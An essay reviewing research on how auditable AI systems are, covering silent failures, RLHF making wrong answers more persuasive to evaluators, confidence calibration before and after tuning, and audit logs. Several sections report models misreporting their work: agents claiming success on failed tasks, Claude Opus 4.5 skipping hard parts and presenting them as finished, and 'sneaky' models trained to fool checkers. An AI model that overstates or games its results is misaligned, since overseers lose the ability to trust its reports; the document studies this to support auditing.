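# Epistemic auditability as a design goal for AI systems

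## What does it mean for an AI system to stay auditable?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against criteria set in advance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats it as a kind of hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a claim about the system, such as that it gets fewer than 5% of tax questions wrong, collects evidence, and asks how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true. Some auditors work for the company that built the system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders do not find these internal audits very credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results. The relevant auditor here is anyone outside the development team who examines a system's behaviour against evidence, such as a regulator, researcher, journalist or customer.

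Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then produce text. Chatbots run on them, and so do agents, which also take actions such as searching a database or sending an email. Ordinary software often fails visibly, by crashing or printing an error code. A language model that has gone wrong tends to keep producing grammatical, reasonable-sounding text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an example from a personal-assistant agent in daily use. A web request failed and returned an error page, and a logging bug put that page into a cache of source material. The model that read the cache made up a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models) and wrote an industry analysis about it. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and every automated test still passed.

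"Epistemic auditability" has no settled definition in the literature. A workable definition is that an AI system is epistemically auditable when someone who did not build it can notice its failures (detection) and work out what kind of failures they are and why they happened (interpretation).

A reader of the false digest who followed the industry might have doubted the story, but nothing in the text pointed to a logging bug. Wu's post-mortems therefore separate the trigger of each incident (the outside event that set it off) from the amplifier (the design flaw that spread it) and the concealer (whatever was missing that would have exposed it sooner). For the digest, the error page would be the trigger, the bug the amplifier, and the concealer something like the lack of any check that the cached text was news. Across 22 incidents, people found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output.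 That figure comes from a single system whose operators also classified the incidents, and it leaves out any failure that nobody has found yet.

Interpreting an AI system's errors matters because different causes need different fixes. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) deals with agents that play games in which players hide their roles. An agent may make a bad move because its evidence is weak, because it uses good evidence poorly, or because a server is overloaded, which better reasoning would not fix.

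Both halves depend on failure signals. A failure signal is anything observable that is more likely when the system is wrong than when it is right, or that helps explain why it went wrong. Error codes, hedges and clumsy contradictions are examples. A silent failure is an error with no available failure signal. Polish means fluency, agreeableness and the absence of obvious blunders, whether or not the output is correct. The worry is that developers who add polish may remove failure signals faster than they remove errors.

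### Auditability and its neighbours

Accuracy measures how often a system is right, while auditability concerns what an outsider can learn about its errors. A very accurate system makes few errors, but an outsider may find them very hard to detect.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the process of using that evidence. Even excellent auditors can fail if the system never recorded what they need.

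Nian and colleagues give the example of an office agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent rewrote the message and got human approval on the second attempt. An auditor with this log cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, such as whether a user gave approval, compliance with that rule is undecidable from the log, however many events it contains. They divide auditability into five dimensions, and the completeness of such records is only a part of these.

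Verma and colleagues define auditability more broadly, as the capacity of a system, including the processes by which people develop and maintain it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against standards. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is making its workings understandable to people. Both help an audit, but neither is strictly necessary. An outsider can learn a good deal about how often a completely sealed model fails by asking it 1,000 questions with known answers. Learning why a sealed model fails is much harder, so explainability matters mostly for the second half of the working definition.

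*AuditMAI* (2024) instead defines auditability by whether the auditor can obtain accurate and relevant material to answer concrete questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term to agents and requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify the agents' decisions and actions. All of these definitions are compatible with epistemic auditability, but none guarantees it. For example, if an agent reads a wrong figure from a database and passes it on, a complete, tamper-proof log will contain the figure, the time and the query, but it may not show that the figure is wrong.

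Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, come closer with a requirement they call falsifiability. An agent should state its claims in a form that lets someone prove them wrong. On request, it should also supply an audit trail showing how it reached the conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions the conclusion would no longer hold. Two invented answers show the difference. "This drug is generally well tolerated" gives a reader very little to check. "Two trials with 400 patients found no serious side effects, and a larger trial that found liver damage would overturn this" may also be false, but an outsider could find that out by looking up the trials or finding a larger one that contradicts them.

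### What a language model exposes

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. Post-training shapes the style of the model's answers as well as their content. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The reward can therefore favour a good-sounding guess over an admission of ignorance.

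A model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some providers export these probabilities, usually as logarithms, so a probability of 0.9 becomes about −0.105 and one of 0.5 becomes about −0.693. Adding the logarithms for an answer's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole answer. These numbers measure how likely the model is to produce a particular string of words, so an auditor can't treat them as the probability that a statement is true. For example, "Paris" and "It is Paris" are equally correct answers to the same question, but the model divides probability between them.

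Stated confidence is the probability or wording that appears in a model's answer, as in "I am 90% sure". The model generates it like any other text, and it need not match the token probabilities. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a small model that Apple installs on its devices and opens to outside developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Apple's interface does not expose the token probabilities, so an outside auditor could not check whether they were more informative. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers, and it has its own measures.

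Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage abstention because they reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In an example from OpenAI's accompanying post of the same name (2025), a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" always scores zero. Abstention is also useful only when the model declines the right requests. The Apple model abstained on only 31% of questions that rested on a false premise, yet refused to summarise 18% of harmless texts.

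A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Marchal and colleagues caution that current chains of thought can be plausible explanations for an output that was already settled, so an auditor cannot simply treat them as a record of how the model reached its conclusion, even though they appear to be one.

### Counting silent failures

To illustrate the difference between accuracy and auditability, suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and can flag any answer with "check this."

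| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 60 |
| Errors with a flag | 80 | 6 |
| Silent failures | 20 | 54 |

Model B is more accurate, at 94% against 90%. It also lets through more than twice as many errors without warning. If *e* is the error rate and *d* is the share of errors that carry a flag, then

silent failure rate = *e*(1 − *d*)

For model A this is 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.020, and for model B it is 0.06 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.054. To match A, the developers of B could raise *d* until the model flags 40 of its 60 errors per thousand, or keep *d* at 0.10 and cut the errors to about 22 per thousand.

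Research on classifiers that can reject doubtful cases, for example in medical diagnosis, uses the same quantity. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call it generalized risk, the share of all cases in which the system is wrong and its answer is accepted anyway. They name the same two ways to prevent silent failures, making fewer errors or better detecting those that remain, and say that any measure used to compare systems should reflect both.

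OpenAI's published comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows a similar split. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Users can take an abstention, like a flagged error, as a sign to look elsewhere, although an abstention contains no answer that could be wrong.

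Newer models differ in the same way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct) of 11%, so it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. The figures do not show how many of the wrong answers came with some warning, so they set an upper limit on the silent failure rate in each test.

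Outside a test, an auditor knows neither *e* nor *d*. Because only flagged errors show up on their own, someone has to check a sample of unflagged answers against the truth to find the silent ones. If neither invented model ever flagged a correct answer, that check would find about 2 errors in every 100 unflagged answers from A (20 of 920) and more than 5 in every 100 from B (54 of 994).

Real systems also flag correct answers, which reviewers then spend time checking. If *f* is the share of correct answers that are flagged, the share of all answers that a reviewer has to open is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. A model that flags everything has no silent failures, but the reviewer still has to check all 1,000 answers because the flags don't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

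*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) gives an idea of how large *f* can be. It studied agents using software tools that sometimes failed. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked properly. A detection rate means little without this false-alarm rate, because an agent that reports problems about a quarter of the time regardless will flag some wrong values by accident, which probably accounts for part of the 58.8%.

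If model A raised false alarms at that rate, it would flag about 241 of its 900 correct answers along with the 80 errors, so about three out of four flags would be false alarms. A reviewer with time to check 100 of these 321 answers, picked at random, would catch about 25 errors. The other 55 flagged errors would reach users unreviewed, along with the 20 silent failures, for a total of about 75. Model B would let through 54 errors if its six flags were all genuine and the reviewer checked them.

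## Do people catch fewer errors as models become more polished?

When a wrong answer comes without a warning, the reader is usually the last check on it. The main evidence that readers catch fewer errors as developers polish their models comes from two 2024 studies. One compared 32 models of different ages and sizes, and the other compared the same models before and after one kind of post-training. Both used models that are now well out of date, and no one seems to have repeated either study with 2026 models, though later studies cover parts of the question.

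### From non-answers to wrong answers

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested ten models from OpenAI's GPT series, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an openly developed family. The models dated from 2020 to 2023, with GPT-4 among the newest. Some were "raw", meaning they had only been pre-trained. Developers had "shaped up" the others, for example by training them to follow instructions or to earn good ratings from people. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and reworked pieces of text, for example by extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant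 answer can be a refusal, an evasion or text that doesn't answer the question.

Difficulty concordance, one of the study's three measures, is how closely a model's failures follow what people find hard. The study used volunteers' expectations to score each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people likely to get it wrong. A model that solved every question up to 60 and none above it would have perfect concordance, and its users would know where to stop trusting it. None of the three model families had such a boundary. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got 60% of questions right even at the easiest level.

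Prompting stability is the chance that an answer stays in the same class when the user rewords the question. For correctness it is

*s* = ½ [P(right again | right) + P(not right again | not right)]

where "again" means under another wording of the same question. The value runs from 0.5 to 1, and shaped-up models generally scored higher. That is welcome, although it may also mean that asking the same thing in other words exposes fewer of their errors.

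Task avoidance changed the most. Shaped-up models gave more correct answers than raw ones, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. In GPT-4 avoidance almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues measure the share of failures that are wrong answers as *i*/(*a* + *i*), where *i* is the number of incorrect answers and *a* the number of avoidant ones. Suppose an older model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 55 right, avoids 5 and gets 40 wrong. The newer model is much more useful, but wrong answers rise from 25% to 89% of its failures. The LLaMA and BLOOM families include pairs of models with identical pre-training, and the shaped-up versions in these pairs also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, so size alone doesn't explain the change.

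Much of the raw models' avoidance was accidental, because they often produced text that nobody could read as an answer. When shaped-up models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they did not know. Saying so is clearly better, but these replies were too few to make up for the drop in accidental avoidance, and avoidance did not reliably increase as questions got harder.

In a second experiment, participants labelled model outputs as correct, incorrect, avoidant or unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers on easy additions and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where checking is simple. On other tasks, the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which human checking was safe. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, participants typically mistook 10% to 40% of wrong answers for correct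 ones. Most participants were not experts in the subjects.

The main results relate these mistakes to question difficulty and don't compare older models with newer ones, so they don't establish that people miss a larger share of a newer model's errors. But the number of missed errors can rise even if the share stays the same. If people miss 30% of wrong answers, they miss 6 from the older model in the example above and 12 from the newer one.

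### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly measured how often people catch errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until it earns high predicted ratings. This training rewards outputs that look correct to raters, whether or not they are correct.

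For question answering, a small model (7 billion parameters) read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

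RLHF produced two versions of the question-answering model. One was trained on a task-specific reward, learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on a general reward, learned from user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing a problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

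| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as right | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

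If correctness stays fixed, these figures also determine how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. An evaluator can err by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. So if approval rises by *a* points and the error rate by *b* points, accepted wrong outputs rise by (*a* + *b*)/2 and accepted right outputs by (*a* − *b*)/2, both as shares of all outputs. In programming, these changes are about +14.4 and −0.1 points, so practically all the new approval went to programs that did not work. With the task-specific reward, they are +10.8 and −4.8 points, so evaluators also accepted fewer correct answers than before.

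Carelessness doesn't explain the decline, because the question-answering evaluators used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the task and reward, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

After RLHF, the model's wrong answers had fewer visible signs of error. Before it, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited invented evidence that was plainly irrelevant. Afterwards they were consistent, and the invented evidence looked like support. In one pair of faulty programs, the pre-RLHF version passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the post-RLHF version only 32.6%. The earlier program was clearly structured, so evaluators could see that it had missed a condition. The later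 one was so tangled that they resorted to writing three tests, all of which it passed. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It works almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted fault, but it did little better than guessing on these unplanned errors.

Persuasiveness could rise without accuracy improving because training rewarded both, and persuasiveness was probably much easier to learn. A small model that misreads long passages can't easily learn to read them better in a short round of training, but it can learn to write arguments that don't contradict themselves. If raters can't tell whether an answer has become more accurate or only more persuasive, their ratings will reward either change.

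A control experiment supports this explanation. It repeated the training with a reward for correctness itself, such as passing every test instead of the two simplest. Correctness went up, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. The problem therefore came largely from what the training rewarded, and less from reinforcement learning itself.

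In the same control, however, rewarding correctness made the question-answering model's explanations unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024) found that training only for right answers could also make written solutions to school mathematics problems harder to check. They then trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people under time pressure got better at judging the helpful model's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky model's, so readable reasoning helps people catch errors only if the training also pushes the model to be right.

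Wen and colleagues tested small models on two kinds of task and gave evaluators little time, which limits how far their figures generalize. An expert with several hours would presumably catch more errors, but many users spend less than three minutes on an answer.

### What readers go by

In a May 2025 survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. But this general knowledge doesn't help anyone identify a particular wrong answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of using language models for health information. The warnings lowered people's trust in the models, but people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on them.

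Readers who can't judge an answer's content tend to rely on its presentation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) describes experiments in which longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanations more closely matched the model's internal confidence.

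Hedging and citations can mislead people as well as help them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) summarizes earlier research which found that hedged wording lowers trust and confident wording raises it, even for wrong answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews some experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust despite providing weak support. The results may depend on whether people open the sources.

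*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, found that neither the length nor the readability of an assistant's answers predicted how much it persuaded people. Both changed along with the warmth and personal tailoring that the experiment was testing, so the results can't cleanly separate the effects.

Agreeableness can also add errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared several models before and after training for warmth. The training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. This was a large increase for some tasks, since the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%.

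Experts also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two.

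That last pattern offers a less worrying explanation for errors becoming harder to spot. If better models make smaller mistakes, people will catch a lower share of them even if the models have not become more persuasive. Smaller mistakes often do less damage, but a misplaced decimal point in a dose is a small change on the page that can seriously harm a patient.

### Models that oversell their work

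Checking gets harder when a model spends hours on a task and then reports on it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the organisation's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts, usually the tricky ones, and then claimed to have finished. Its reports listed everything it had done, sometimes with neat check marks, and played down or omitted what it had not done. Other AI models he used as reviewers often accepted its excuses. His impression is that models' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do the work, especially where results are hard to check.

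Greenblatt is reporting his own experience as a practitioner and gives no count of tasks or failures. He points out that he uses the models for unusually hard jobs with little supervision, which probably makes the problem more common and easier to see. He found Opus 4.6 noticeably better than 4.5. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something like it would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the result. When he asked the model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

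*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured a similar behaviour, counting how often agents that had failed a task reported success anyway. On a test of simulated customer service, the rate was around 30% to 35% for two Anthropic models, 40% to 50% for Google's Gemini and the Chinese model GLM-5, and higher still for Alibaba's Qwen models. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, it was 75.8% overall. The rate fell to 3% in the telecom part of the customer service test, where the simulated customer could check for itself whether the problem was solved. Telecom tasks may differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that false reports depend a good deal on whether anyone else can see the result.

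The behaviour still appears in research on newer systems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in September 2026. Asking a model to defend its answer may not help either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasive tactics such as flattery.

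### Do fewer errors make up for it?

A model with few, well-hidden errors may still be safer than one with many obvious ones. We can test this by comparing silent failure rates, *e*(1 − *d*), where *e* is a model's error rate and *d* is the share of errors that readers catch. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the share that people missed rose so much that the models would have had to make 33% to 38% fewer errors to keep the number of missed errors level. They made about as many as before, so people missed more errors overall.

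Newer models have sometimes cut their errors by much more than that, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, where the drop came almost entirely from declining to answer more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided answering. *KGHaluBench* also compared two smaller models with equal knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B abstained more and gave wrong answers 30.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% for Gemma-2-9B.

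The trend isn't uniform. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reports findings by the news-rating company NewsGuard that popular chatbots had stopped declining questions they lacked the information to answer, and repeated falsehoods in about one answer in three, more than in 2024. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse than older models at summarising research. Their summaries made broader claims than the original articles, which a reader who sees only the summary can hardly notice. Models newer than GPT-4 also still get some easy questions wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from common tests and found that almost every leading model of early 2025 made mistakes on almost every test.

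Success may also make people check less. Axios raises the possibility that people will stop checking facts altogether once AI is right often enough. There is a limit to how much this can cost, because readers can't catch less than nothing. If the old model's error rate was *e*₀ and readers caught a share *d*₀ of its errors, a new model with error rate *e*₁ is sure to let fewer errors through whenever

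*e*₁ < *e*₀(1 − *d*₀)

even if nobody checks it at all. Physicians who catch a third of the errors in drafted messages would be better off with any model that makes more than a third fewer, provided the errors are equally serious. The student programmers caught about 70% of the faulty programs before RLHF, so for them the same guarantee would need a cut of more than 70%. The objection is therefore strongest where human checking was already poor, and weakest where people used to check well and might stop.

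## What does training do to a model's own signs of doubt?

Software as well as readers can guard against a language model's wrong answers. The model assigns a probability to everything it writes, and if that probability is low when the model is wrong, software can hold back the doubtful answers before anyone reads them. After pre-training, models are often quite good at giving wrong answers low probabilities, but post-training tends to make them worse at it.

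### GPT-4 before and after

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that compare the probability GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) but not afterwards. GPT-4 was still about as good at choosing answers, averaging 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams.

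Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the charts, explain why a model tends to leave pre-training well calibrated. Pre-training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose it gives 90% to claims that are right 70% of the time. Its average penalty is −(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.76, and lowering those probabilities to 70% would cut the penalty to 0.61. Training makes easy improvements of this kind, so few remain at the end.

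Rewarding a model for correct answers, by contrast, can make its probabilities less accurate. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these figures are accurate. It is right 52% of the time if it picks answers in those proportions (0.6² + 0.4²), but 60% of the time if it always picks A. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The probability now reflects how firmly training has settled on an answer, and is a much weaker guide to the evidence for it.

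*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes a similar distinction on theoretical grounds. It predicts that models trained on the pre-training loss will give calibrated answers, but gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or preference training. It also predicts that a chain of thought can break calibration, because reasoning lets a model reach answers it could not have predicted from the question alone.

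Some of this damage is easy to repair. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), models looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but a single temperature adjustment largely fixed the problem. The model's raw scores are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. At the paper's temperature of 2.5, a probability of 95% on a yes-or-no question falls to 76%. The paper warns that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no such adjustment can undo.

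On yes-or-no questions, a temperature adjustment moves every probability closer to 50% but never changes how the answers rank by confidence. It can therefore restore calibration but not discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. So an auditor needs to know whether post-training has only made the probabilities too extreme or has also reduced discrimination.

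### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, provide evidence on both. They compared five open base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with the instruction-tuned versions that the developers released. Each model answered 22,267 short factual questions, 12,509 of them from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and the rest from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's *T* tokens:

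*p̄* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*)

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99 scores 0.96, although the probability of the whole string is 0.88. Huang and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a confident error if it scored 0.95 or more. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 98.6% of them.

| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Accuracy |
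|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% → 24.8% | 52.3% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% → 25.6% | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% → 10.7% | 55.3% → 45.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% → 10.5% | 57.7% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% → 23.5% | 51.0% → 43.4% |

The fourth column is calculated from the paper's counts. When a base model gave an answer a confidence of 0.95 or more, it was right 96% to 97% of the time, which is close to what that confidence implies. The tuned models were right 74% to 89% of the time. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, about four times as many answers reached 0.95 after tuning, and the share of them that were wrong was also about four times as large, which explains the sixteenfold increase in errors at that level.

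The base models' low counts came with many false alarms. If a reviewer had to check every answer scored below 0.95, they would check about 89% of the answers from the base version of Mistral-7B, including 80% of the correct ones. With the tuned version, they would check 75%, including 55% of the correct ones. The filter catches 99% of the base version's errors and 89% of the tuned version's. A reviewer might well prefer the tuned model, as long as someone knows that 6% of all its answers are wrong and pass the filter.

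A stricter cut-off doesn't help much. Among the tuned Mistral-7B's answers with confidence above 0.95, removing the least confident fifth raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. If tuning had only rescaled the models' confidence, the errors should have been concentrated near the bottom of that range, and removing the lowest fifth should have caught more of them.

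### Asking the same question again

A model's uncertainty can also show in how much its answers vary. Semantic entropy measures this by asking a question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and calculating

SE = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. "Paris" and "It is Paris" fall into one group, so differences in phrasing don't count as disagreement. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If seven name one city and three another, it is 0.61, and ten different cities give 2.30. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) converts the result into a confidence with exp(−SE), which gives 1, 0.54 and 0.10 for these cases.

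Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance. It did worse in the tuned models because they kept making the same mistake. When the researchers resampled the confident errors ten times, 68.4% of them produced the same false name.

The drop may partly reflect the choice of answers. In a related test restricted to answers the model gave a probability above 0.95, agreement between repeated answers scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. A model will usually repeat such an answer whether or not it is correct, so agreement does very little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The method may work better on the rest of a tuned model's answers.

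Rewording a question may reveal more of a model's doubt than repeating it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that changes in wording accounted for a larger share of the chat version's variation. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that shaped-up models are usually more stable under rewording. A chat model may vary less overall, while most of its remaining variation appears only when the wording changes.

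### The chat format and other limits

Instruction-tuned models normally receive a question inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Huang and colleagues tested whether the template causes the overconfidence by removing it and giving three tuned models a bare question to complete.

| Model | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
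|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so training clearly matters. Huang and colleagues conclude that training accounts for most of the effect, but their counts don't support this well. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included two worked examples, while the bare prompt listed in the appendix has none.

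*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. This suggests that the format also affects a model's confidence, so auditors should test a system in the format that its users see.

The exact multipliers deserve some caution because the reported figures vary. The tuned Qwen3-8B makes 1,768 confident errors in the main results and 924 in the template test. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after tuning in the main results but rises in an appendix that breaks those results down by dataset. Even if accuracy did fall, that could explain little of the effect, because the total number of errors grew by only 14% to 24%.

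All five pairs are small open models answering questions in a few words. GPT-4, a far larger model, also lost calibration, but that result is from 2023 and is for multiple-choice questions. Companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison on current ones.

Training may even improve calibration in other senses. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures whether a model's uncertainty while it generates text matches its actual loss on human text. Instruction tuning reduced the mismatch in most of the model families tested, but the mismatch grew in Llama 3, possibly because of a problem with how the software split text into tokens.

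### How preference training widens the gap

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. Each example contains a question, an answer that raters chose and one that they rejected. DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(*β*Δ)

Δ = ln [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − ln [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy made before training assigns to it, and *β* is a setting, often 0.1. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

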